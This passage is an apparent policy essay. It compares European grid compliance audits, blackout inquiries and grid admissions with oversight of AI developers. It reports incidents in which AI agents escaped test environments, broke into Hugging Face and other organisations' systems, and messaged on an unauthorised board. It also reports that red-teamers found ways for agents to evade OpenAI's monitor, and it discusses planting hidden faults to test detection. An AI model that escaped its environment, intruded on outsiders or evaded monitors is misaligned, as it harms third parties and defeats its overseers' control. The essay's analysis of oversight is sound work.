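UCTE published these results in November 2006, the same month that E.ON Netz's mistakes split the grid. The overall verdict now looks too favorable, but many of the low ratings were for work that neighboring operators had to do together, such as exchanging data and agreeing on joint action at their borders. Poor coordination between neighbors was one of the two main causes of the disturbance. UCTE had therefore found an important weakness through its questionnaires, but it had no time and little power to correct it.

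Later rounds used three levels: fully compliant, sufficiently compliant and non-compliant. UCTE also began counting missing answers as non-compliance. In 2008 it asked again about 16 especially important rules. Operators raised their earlier ratings in 52 cases and lowered them in 99. UCTE took this as a sign that operators were assessing themselves more thoroughly. That is plausible, but a decline in compliance could have produced the same figures.

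UCTE interpreted similar ratings differently depending on which operator had given them. It attributed the low ratings that E.ON Netz, RWE and two other operators gave themselves mainly to "strong self-criticism", but considered the non-compliance of MEPSO, North Macedonia's operator, beyond doubt. UCTE may have been right about all five, but it admitted that operators rated the same situation differently because they lacked precise criteria.

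UCTE made its first two audit visits in October 2008, to the Dutch operator TenneT and Vattenfall's grid company in Germany. The audits broadly confirmed the companies' ratings, but both companies had volunteered, and volunteers are likely to be well prepared, so the results are weak evidence about other operators. ENTSO-E (2010) then planned about seven audits a year, enough to visit every operator at least once every five years. It finished the first cycle in 2014.

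By then the audit procedure was thorough, at least on paper. ENTSO-E's *Compliance Monitoring Program 2016* (2015) required each audit team to have at least three experts, with no two from the same company and none from the audited operator or neighboring operators. The operator received a questionnaire at least eight weeks before the visit. The auditors then inspected its facilities, read its procedures and interviewed its engineers and managers, mainly to verify the ratings it had given itself the year before. ENTSO-E published the findings with the operator's response. ENTSO-E's *Compliance Audit Report REE* (2015), on Spain's operator, and *Compliance Audit Report ELES* (2015), on Slovenia's, are each about 45 pages long and followed two-day visits.

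An operator that fell short had to file an action plan with deadlines. If it missed the deadlines, the head of the operators' regional assembly could send it a formal letter specifying what it had to do and by when. The operator could appeal to the assembly but could not vote on its own case.

UCTE had little power to enforce the letter. UCTE (2008) admitted that operators did not have to obey its directives, even those issued against an imminent threat, because the contract did not provide for such directives. It appealed to operators' professional pride and hoped that a directive would prompt another operator to start a case under the contract. In 2010, ENTSO-E still described the program as in transition to an enforceable one. UCTE's accounts of the program in 2006 and 2008 mention no operator being put on the blackboard and no award of damages, although the 2006 disturbance had given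 other members grounds to seek both.

After that disturbance, CRE, the French energy regulator, called for a legally binding framework with fully effective compliance monitoring. The EU took more than a decade to provide one. According to ENTSO-E, the operators' 2019 contract replaced both the Multilateral Agreement and the Operation Handbook. Inside the EU, operating rules are now law, and national regulators enforce them. The rules also set frequency quality targets and provide for monitoring them, so some of the evidence no longer depends on questionnaires.

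EU law requires national regulators to have the power to fine a transmission system operator up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, a much stronger threat than being listed on a blackboard for a year. But a regulator has to fine its own country's operator, sometimes for harm in another country. Operators outside the EU are still accountable to one another under the new contract.

### Did peer pressure work?

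Peer pressure was good at getting operators to look for problems. Preparing answers to the 2008 questionnaire led neighboring operators to consult each other, and some discovered that procedures they were supposed to share were incomplete or did not exist. ENTSO-E's *Sub Group Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement* describes the purpose of the checks as helping operators reach full compliance. The program also took little staff time. Operators spent an average of about 25 hours on the questionnaire, and UCTE thought one full-time employee could support the whole process.

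Embarrassment worked much less well when an operator could not or would not comply. In the 2018 dispute between Serbia and Kosovo, every operator on the continent knew where the missing energy had gone, and ENTSO-E publicly named those it held responsible, but the shortage still returned in July. Embarrassment is most effective on an operator that can comply and cares what other operators think.

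Large blackouts are too rare to show whether peer pressure worked. North America's fines did not prevent the cascade of 2011. A better test would compare what operators claimed with what auditors found. Seven audits of 16 rules each would give 112 comparisons. If operators claimed full compliance in 100 of these and auditors agreed with only 80 of those claims, a fifth of the claims would be wrong. If that share fell from one year to the next, the program would at least be making operators' claims more accurate.

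ENTSO-E had most of the data needed for such a test, since each audit checked an operator's self-assessment answers from the previous year. In 2010 it planned to choose some operators for audit at random and others because they had returned poor questionnaires. Anyone doing the comparison would have to analyze the two groups separately, since the second group would make self-assessment look worse than it was.

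### How large would AI fines have to be?

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. The table compares these limits with a daily fine like NERC's for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day.

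| | Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| Daily fine like NERC's, for one violation that lasts 90 days | $142 million | 1 day |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 10 minutes |

Whether these fines would deter a developer depends on how much it gains from a breach and how likely it is to be caught. The developer in the previous section saved a net $15 million by skipping its safety tests. If regulators detect one such breach in five, the fine has to exceed $75 million to make the breach unprofitable. New York's fine is far too small. A daily fine like NERC's would pass $75 million after 48 days, and the EU's maximum is twenty times that amount.

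Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, as NERC's record shows. But even a fine of 0.2 percent of revenue, the share that Florida Power & Light paid, would cost this developer about $100 million, which is still enough to deter ordinary cases of skimping. The EU's limit is therefore well above what those cases require.

The EU's maximum fine is less likely to deter breaches when developers are racing. If skipping required tests let a developer release a model three months early and earn an extra $500 million in profit, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion, well above the EU's maximum. Regulators would then need other powers. The European Commission's ability to restrict a model's access to the market would probably be a stronger deterrent, because it takes away the profit from the breach.

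Daily fines suit breaches that a company can end, such as leaving a model's weights on poorly protected servers, because they give the company a reason to act quickly. Daily fines make little sense when a developer publishes the weights of an untested model, because the developer cannot take them back. A single large penalty fits this case better, and preventing the release would be better still.

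Penalties must also leave companies willing to report their own mistakes. If a developer expects the same fine whether it reports an incident or regulators discover it, it is better off staying silent. Regulators could copy NERC's discount for self-reports and add a much heavier penalty for concealment. They should also sort reports by risk from the start, so that a serious break-in by an AI agent does not wait behind hundreds of reports about late paperwork. FERC insisted that minor reports stay on file, and AI regulators should keep them too, because twenty small lapses in one company's security team may together deserve more attention than one moderate lapse elsewhere.

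### Inspectors inside AI companies

AI developers compete, so they cannot easily inspect one another as European grid operators did. Governments and independent evaluators will have to carry out most inspections.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Annual audits are frequent by the grid's standards, but AI models change much more from year to year than power lines do, and a developer may release several models between audits. Auditors would therefore need to examine how the company decides on each release as well as the model it is currently selling.

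Some developers have voluntarily gone further. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

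Evaluators who stay for months can see much more than ENTSO-E's auditors could in two days. But they need the developers' consent, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to be in the bank. Evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. An agreed scope also gives the company a say in what evaluators examine. ENTSO-E's operators had no such say, because the group that ran the audits chose which rules to check. A law could give AI evaluators the same independence by letting a regulator choose the scope, with part of it drawn at random.

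METR's first major review does not suggest that access made it reluctant to criticize. On 20 October 2026, it published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

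UCTE's three-level scale would not have captured most of this. Anthropic rated the risk as low and METR agreed, so an auditor filling in a form would have confirmed the company's answer. They disagreed about why the risk was low, which matters because models' limited ability will stop being a reassurance as they improve. A developer's self-assessment should therefore state what its conclusion depends on, so that auditors can tell when it no longer holds.

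Through its inside access, METR also saw some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was one review of one company, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it is a good reason not to rely on published self-assessments alone.

Redactions limit what the public can learn even from an independent evaluator. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a legitimate concern, but readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. Regulators should receive the full version in confidence, much as FERC receives details of security violations that NERC keeps from the public.

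An international agreement would also need audits of the national regulators, since a careless regulator could approve careless companies for years. NERC's incomplete audits of its regional bodies show how easily a supervisor can neglect such audits. ENTSO-E excluded auditors from neighboring operators because they had an interest in the result. An AI agreement could similarly exclude auditors from countries with competing frontier developers. Experts from Australia, Kenya and Singapore, for example, could audit the American regulator.

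### What auditors can check without a measure of safety

Grid auditors usually check whether a company tested its relays on schedule or kept trees away from its lines, rather than measuring reliability itself, because decades of blackouts have shown that these practices matter. AI auditors have much less experience of this kind, so a developer could pass every check and still release a dangerous model. UCTE warned of a milder version of this problem in 2006, when it said that satisfying formal checks could become more important than meeting the technical standards.

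Auditors can still find out whether a developer ran the tests it reported, on the version it released and with the effort it claimed. They can compare the published summary with the original records, ask who had the authority to stop a release, and look at what that person did the last time a test result crossed a limit.

Another method is to attack a safeguard and see whether it holds. In 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reported in October that they found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers did not need an agreed measure of safety to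 find this gap. OpenAI could have honestly answered yes to a questionnaire that asked only whether it monitored its agents.

The hardest thing to check is whether a test that finds no fault would have caught one, which was one of METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods. Auditors could measure this by planting faults. They might train ten copies of a model to hide a dangerous behavior, mix them with ten ordinary copies and ask the developer's testers to identify the faulty ones. If the testers found seven of the ten and raised no false alarms, their method would miss about 30 percent of such faults.

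Regulators could use that figure to interpret later results. If a new model had a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault before testing, a clean result from this method would reduce the chance to about 3 percent. With a method that missed 90 percent of faults, the chance would still be about 9 percent, so they would have learned almost nothing from the test.

The true miss rate would probably be higher than the measured one, because faults that arise on their own in training may be harder to find than planted ones. Auditors would also have to keep the planted faults secret and change them for each audit. Otherwise, developers could prepare their testers to find only those faults.

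## Investigating failures that cross borders

Audits miss some faults, which are discovered only when the grid fails. Investigators then need records from every country involved, including from companies that may be at fault. After Italy's blackout in 2003, the Italian, French and Swiss authorities published conflicting accounts. European rules now specify in advance which failures need a joint inquiry and who may take part. AI has no such procedure. When models from several developers broke into outside organizations' systems during tests in 2026, the developers began by investigating themselves.

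### What triggers an inquiry

European grid operators rank incidents on a scale from 0 to 3, which EU law requires ENTSO-E to maintain. Level 0 is for anomalies, level 1 for noteworthy incidents, level 2 for extensive ones and level 3 for blackouts. Most of the criteria are measurements. For instance, a grid counts as blacked out if its operator has lost more than half the demand in its area, or if there has been no voltage for at least three minutes and the operator has started its restoration plan. These criteria leave a government that wants to avoid an inquiry little room to argue that the event was not serious enough.

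ENTSO-E covers incidents at every level in an annual report. After a level 2 or 3 incident, an expert panel must also find the causes and recommend improvements. A level 3 incident meets the threshold for a second inquiry, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. TSCNET is one of Europe's regional coordination centers, which run joint safety calculations for groups of TSOs. The centers conduct the second inquiry themselves. They must publish their report, and ACER may issue its own recommendations, under a procedure that ENTSO-E helped write.

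The level 2 classification lets Europe learn from failures that don't cause a blackout. According to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), the continental grid split in two on 8 January 2021. Operators rejoined the halves within an hour and the outages were temporary, but a panel investigated the split because it was classified as level 2.

ENTSO-E's *Public Consultation of proposed ICS Methodology update* explains that work on a new version of the scale began in 2022, to remove ambiguities and clarify how the panels operate and how long they may take. The new version was due to apply from 1 January 2026, too late for the largest inquiry so far.

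### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Roughly 30,000 MW of demand disappeared, and the Spanish high-voltage grid was not fully back until about four the next morning. A small area of France near the border had brief disruptions, but the rest of Europe was almost unaffected. It was the first blackout on the European grid to spread because the voltage was too high, whereas those of 2003 and 2006 had spread through overloaded lines.

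Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, energy that alternating current passes back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering it to customers. Equipment raises the voltage around it when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so voltage tends to climb when less power is flowing. Power plants and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb the excess.

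ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the trouble back to 10:30, when the voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably. In the half hour before the blackout, power also oscillated across the grid as groups of generators sped up and slowed down against one another. The French and Spanish operators calmed the oscillations by following an agreed protocol. Their actions also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

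Red Eléctrica, the Spanish operator, had fewer defenses than usual by then. Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so its staff had disconnected some shunt reactors. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and the staff, who switched the reactors by hand, had no time to connect the rest.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada |
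| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing 928 MW disconnected in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, and Iberia dropped out of step with the rest of the continent |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

The three large losses, all of wind and solar plants, totaled 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. Smaller losses in the minute before brought the total to just over 2,500 MW. That was less than the continent's shared reserve of 3,000 MW, so the missing power alone should not have caused a blackout. But the plants had also been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage, which made more plants disconnect to protect themselves.

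Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to push voltage up further.

The panel found no single cause. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin below the voltage at which plants disconnect. Conventional plants had to match a target for reactive power at least 75 percent of the time, so a plant could miss its target for six hours a day and still comply. Some plants did not meet even this requirement, and their owners paid no penalty for falling short. The requirement also did not specify how fast a plant had to respond to a change in voltage.

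Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. If such a plant absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 after cutting its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Many plants also had protective settings that differed from the requirements or were unsuitable for the grid, so they disconnected when their support was most needed.

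The rules allowed several of these weaknesses. An auditor checking compliance the week before the blackout could have approved the plants with the fixed ratio and the reactors that staff switched by hand. The rules were found to be inadequate only after the blackout and a long inquiry.

### A panel that assigns no blame

ENTSO-E set up the panel on 12 May 2025, two weeks after the blackout. Klaus Kaschnitz of Austria's grid operator and Richárd Balog of Hungary's led it, and the blackout had affected neither company. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists all 49 members, of whom 30 came from ACER and national regulators and most of the rest from grid operators. Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart had one expert each, so the companies under examination could explain their grids but could not dominate the findings.

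The panel met 16 times. It first established what had happened and published that account on 3 October 2025. Its final report, published on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout, added causes and recommendations. By then the members had agreed on the sequence of events, so they could debate the causes without also disputing the facts.

The final report disclaims any intention to "allocate or imply any liability or responsibility to any party" and leaves that to the national authorities. Responsibility was already disputed in Spain, where the government and Red Eléctrica had published separate reports in the same week of June 2025. The government faulted Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few plants that could control voltage, and the plants for absorbing too little reactive power. Red Eléctrica blamed the plants, while aelec, an association of large power companies, blamed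 Red Eléctrica.

Politicians, meanwhile, argued about whether Spain relied too much on renewable energy and should keep its nuclear plants. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the government and some experts rejected the claim that renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout. The panel's findings do not settle that argument. Wind and solar plants failed to control voltage partly because Spain's rules did not require them to, and some conventional plants failed to do so even though the rules required it.

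The report avoids assigning blame but makes clear which failings concerned Red Eléctrica's equipment, which concerned the plants and which concerned the rules. The panel that agreed the text included experts from Spain's operator and its regulator, who might well have rejected a verdict on who should pay. The drawback is that customers who want compensation must wait for the Spanish authorities or the courts.

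The panel also struggled to get data, and wrote to the Spanish government and Red Eléctrica to request it. Some data had never been recorded. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the grid had too few phasor measurement units, devices that take precisely timed readings many times a second, for the panel to fully reconstruct the oscillations. For the smallest solar installations, such as those on houses, the panel had one equipment maker's reports of disconnections and had to estimate the total loss.

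The 472-page report makes 21 recommendations, by Digital Substation's count. They cover voltage control, oscillations, protective settings, emergency plans and restoration. One is to test every three years whether plants can restart without outside power, and another is to standardize how operators share data after an incident. ENTSO-E says the technology for all the recommendations already exists.

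The thoroughness of the investigation into the Iberian blackout delayed its warning to other grid operators. North Macedonia lost power on 18 May 2025, less than three weeks after the blackout. A separate 18-member panel concluded in April 2026 that high voltage was the cause there too, according to Balkan Green Energy News. No inquiry could have finished in three weeks, but the case supports sending other operators a provisional warning long before the final report.

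### The task force of 2003

The United States and Canada had no standing investigation procedure in 2003. Their leaders therefore set up a joint task force on 20 August, six days after the blackout, to find the causes and recommend ways to prevent a repeat, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*. The task force published its final report on 5 April 2004, less than eight months later. It named FirstEnergy and described the company's failings in detail, which the European panels avoid.

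Governments ran this inquiry, whereas TSOs and regulators ran the Iberian one. Government leadership gave the inquiry speed and political weight, but it also meant that two friendly governments had to agree within a week to investigate together. Europe's incident scale removes the need to reach such an agreement when governments are most tempted to defend their own companies.

The task force was better than most inquiries at following up. It had found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, whose lessons the industry had not fully applied. The governments therefore extended its mandate by a year to see that its 46 recommendations took effect, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). The task force continued until September 2006, when it published the *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006).

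By then there had been progress on all 46 recommendations, according to a 2007 review by the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC). The work was not complete, since the mandatory standards that headed the list were still not in force in the United States. According to ElectricNet (2006), the task force believed that an identifiable organization could be held accountable for each recommendation that still needed work.

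### Confidential data and foreign observers

In 2012 FERC and the Canadian governments' electricity working group agreed on how to share data in later inquiries. Natural Resources Canada's *Principles for Data Sharing* (2012) sets out the terms, which apply when NERC or one of its cross-border regional bodies investigates a disturbance that affects both countries. Each affected government may then send observers.

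Suppose a failure in Michigan blacks out part of Ontario, and an Ontario official on NERC's team asks for the Michigan company's confidential relay settings. NERC normally needs written consent from both the company and FERC before showing the official the settings. If either refuses, it must give its reasons in writing. If both agree, the official may read the settings but may not keep a record of them, because they concern equipment outside Ontario's jurisdiction. Observers must also warn the others of any law at home, such as a public records law, that could force them to disclose what they see.

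Observers may not help draft the report or sign it. This keeps governments from negotiating over its wording, but a government that disagrees with a finding will not have signed the report. The final analysis is public except for confidential parts, and each government may still open its own investigation.

None of this has legal force, and a company at fault can keep its records from the neighboring country's regulator by refusing consent, though NERC can still use them. The principles work because both countries already accept NERC as the investigator and only have to settle how much of the investigation their officials may see.

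### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. OpenAI investigated internally and also let in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their findings, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note a redaction.

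Earlier accounts had described one or two agents, but the outside inquiry found that about 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages on a board that nobody at OpenAI had authorized. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed everything.

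OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The models were taking hacking tests that were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error left the tests connected. Irregular, an outside company that partnered with Anthropic on the tests, opened its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

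The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. These revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that initially lasts eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

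Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that it should not have relied on what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what the model believed. Anthropic would have avoided this mistake if it had published the facts first and the causes later, as the European panels do.

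The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, also had an incident. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In this case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

The European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October its AI Office sent them formal requests for information, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use. The Commission also wanted to know whether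 any victims were in the EU, Stanciuc reports.

By 6 December it had still not opened a formal investigation, and the decision could be delayed until January. A lawyer told The Next Web that it can fine a company just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers. The AI Act has a research exemption, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

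### Reporting deadlines

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them 15 days. A developer that identified a reportable incident on the morning of 1 March would owe New York a report by 4 March and California one by 16 March. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the incident were such a breach, a developer that had signed the code would owe a third report by 6 March.

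The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under California's SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins, so California's law may not have required the developers to report them, and New York's law was not yet in force.

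A reporting deadline doesn't help until someone notices the incident. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months later, so even a 72-hour limit would have produced a report only in August. On a grid, a large failure shows up immediately in the frequency or voltage. AI regulators would gain more from requiring developers to search their test records regularly than from shortening the deadline by a few days.

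### Running the case through a grid inquiry

The first step would be to rank the incident, but AI has no official scale for this. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database, labels events as incidents or hazards, but the label doesn't require anyone to act. A usable scale would need criteria that people can check within days. Level 1 could mean that a model left its permitted environment, level 2 that it entered another organization's systems, and level 3 that it caused injury or major damage or that its developer could not stop it. All the break-ins into outside organizations would rank as level 2 and require a panel. A scale based on the number of agents would have ranked the Hugging Face incident far too low at first.

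The grid's procedure for choosing a panel is the part that most clearly would not work for AI. An Austrian engineer can lead an inquiry into the Spanish grid because Austria's operator gains nothing if the findings embarrass Spain. Every company with comparable experience of frontier models competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and several have had incidents of their own. Among other possible investigators, Irregular took part in the tests that went wrong, and the British institute had an incident with one of the same models. METR is not a competitor, but it depends on the developers for access.

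Government testers from countries without a leading developer, such as Canada, Japan or Singapore, could lead the panel instead. They would have less experience than the developers' staff, so METR and similar groups could supply technical experts. Competitors could answer written questions without seeing the evidence. The Iberian panel, on which regulators held 30 of the 49 seats, suggests that an inquiry can work without an industry majority.

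Evidence would be easier to collect because developers' records are far more complete than those of the Spanish grid, but only the developer can search them. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its widest search had flagged. It also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the worst of the incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. The widest search did find all four known cases, but a panel should still run its own search with a different model.

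Trade secrets need not prevent this. METR's agreement shows that a developer will open confidential records to outsiders who do not compete with it. Other governments would find it harder to get access. Under rules like those of 2012, a French observer would need written consent from both Anthropic and an American authority, and would receive written reasons if either refused. That might satisfy allies, but it would be of little use to China, which could hope at most for a warning through the incident channel that it and the United States announced in September 2026.

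Finding the cause is the step where AI investigators have an advantage over grid investigators. Nobody can repeat Spain's blackout with more reactors connected, but Anthropic could restart its models from points in the middle of an incident and change the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This result helped overturn the July explanation. A panel could repeat such experiments only if the developer had kept the exact version of the model, so the duty to preserve it should begin when the developer discovers the incident.

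The Iberian panel could publish the details of faulty settings because they are of little use to a saboteur. A full account of how an AI agent entered a company's systems might help others do the same, but companies with similar systems need it to protect themselves. A panel investigating an AI incident would have to write two versions of its report, warn exposed companies privately, and release the technical details once those companies had fixed the weakness. Developers may not always object to openness, since Anthropic published the entire transcript of the incident that worried it most.

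Keeping the inquiry separate from punishment would also be harder. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered their first disclosures and now face possible fines over the same events. If developers conclude that searching their records leads to penalties, they may search less carefully. The Commission can hardly promise to ignore what it learns, but it could use its own powers to gather evidence for a penalty and leave the panel's interviews out of the case. It could also treat early disclosure as a reason to lower the fine, as NERC's regional bodies do.

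Eleven months would be too long for an inquiry into an AI incident, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. By September, Anthropic had already tested two newer models in a simulation of the worst incident. The newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5. A panel might publish the facts after one month and the causes after three.

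Someone would then need to enforce its recommendations. After the 2026 break-ins, each developer drew up its own list of improvements. Anthropic, for example, now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards. Under the task force's approach, a named organization other than Anthropic would be responsible for checking that testers meet them.

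## Admitting, restricting and excluding states, including rivals

Members of a shared grid can refuse to connect a newcomer, and in principle they can disconnect a member that breaks the rules. In Europe, the power to refuse has worked much better than the power to disconnect. Ukraine and the Baltic states spent years preparing their grids to meet the continental operators' conditions. But UCTE never expelled anyone, and nobody carried out the 2018 threat to suspend Serbia's operator.

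Governments have similar powers over AI developers abroad because they control access to customers, chips and computing. Those powers have the same weaknesses as disconnection from a grid, and governments also cannot cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded.

### Admitting Ukraine and Moldova

Until February 2022, Moldova's grid and most of Ukraine's ran at the same frequency as Russia's, and the Russian operator organized frequency control for the whole area. Ukraine and the EU had planned a connection to continental Europe since 2005. In June 2017 the continental operators signed agreements with the Ukrainian operator Ukrenergo and the Moldovan operator Moldelectrica that set out what the two had to do before connecting.

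One condition was a period of running alone. A small grid attached to a large one looks stable even if its own plants respond badly, because the large grid steadies it. The only sure way to test whether it is stable on its own is to disconnect it and watch the frequency. Ukraine's isolation test ran from 24 to 27 February 2022, according to CMS's *Ukrainian energy system joins unified European electricity system ENTSO-E*. Russia invaded within hours of the test's start. The connection to Europe was not due until 2023 (Swissgrid, 2022).

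Ukraine never went back to the Russian grid. On 27 February Ukrenergo asked the continental operators for an emergency connection, and Moldelectrica did the same a day later. The operators concluded on 11 March that the connection was feasible and linked both countries on 16 March. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe successful synchronisation with Ukraine and Moldova power systems* (2022) says that the two countries had not finished the required measures. The operators compensated with temporary precautions on grid stability, operations, legal questions and cybersecurity, and monitored the connection around the clock. They could do this in 17 days because they had been studying the Ukrainian grid for nearly five years.

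Ukraine and Moldova got physical support at once but had to wait for the commercial benefits. The operators did not agree on steps toward trading electricity with Ukraine until June 2022, according to the European Commission's *Further progress on integrating Ukraine and Moldova into European electricity market* (2022). ENTSO-E's *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project with Ukrenergo* (2023) reports that in November 2023 Ukrenergo met the key technical requirements for a permanent connection and the operators raised the limit on exports to the two countries from 1,200 to 1,700 MW. Moldova has moved more slowly. In February 2026, almost four years after the connection, its government was still asking for the check of its market rules that is required before it can join the EU's common electricity market, according to the Moldovan Ministry of Energy's *Ministry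 of Energy Submits Letter to the Energy Community Secretariat* (2026).

The existing members appear to have taken on little extra risk. *Initial analysis of the impact of the Ukrainian power grid synchronization* (Böttcher, Rydin Gorjão, Beck and colleagues, 2022) compared the continental frequency in the four weeks before and after the connection. Random fluctuations grew slightly. A slow swing between the eastern and western ends of the grid became stronger, and its period shortened from 7.8 to 6.9 seconds. The paper concluded that the enlarged grid was as stable as before, though four weeks of data cannot show whether rare, large failures had become more likely.

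### How the Baltic states left Russia's grid

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became independent of Moscow in 1991 and joined NATO in 2004, but until February 2025 they shared a grid with Russia and Belarus and relied on them to manage its frequency. The arrangement, known as BRELL after the five countries' initials, continued for almost three years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The Baltic states' shared grid with Russia lasted because leaving was expensive. The Baltic governments had made leaving a strategic priority in 2007, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Baltic states cut energy ties with Russia, but new risks emerge*. The Estonian Competition Authority's *Synchronisation of the Baltic States' electricity system with continental Europe* puts the cost of the grid investments at about €1.6 billion for the three countries and Poland. The EU paid around three-quarters,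 but people still questioned for years whether the project made sense, according to *Baltic States Synchronise Electricity Grids with the EU* from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. Russia also had a reason to keep the grid together, because its Kaliningrad region, which lies between Lithuania and Poland, would have to run on its own once the Baltic states left.

The continental operators set their conditions for admission in an agreement of May 2019. In July 2024 the Baltic operators notified Russia that they would not extend the BRELL agreement beyond 7 February 2025, according to the Council of the European Union (2025). They disconnected at 9:09 on 8 February, according to *In one heartbeat with Europe* by AST, the Latvian operator. The three countries then ran their grid alone for almost 29 hours, tested it, and joined continental Europe at 14:05 on 9 February. Consumers were unaffected.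 After a trial period, the three operators became permanent members of the continental group on 25 November 2025, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project* (2025).

By 2022 the Baltic states regarded Russia as a threat to their existence, but their operators kept their grids synchronized with Russia's because disconnecting then would have carried a serious risk of blackouts. They left when they had finished building a better connection. Until then, Russia could have used the shared grid to threaten them at any time, but each year of work on the new connection weakened that threat.

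### Keeping Switzerland half out

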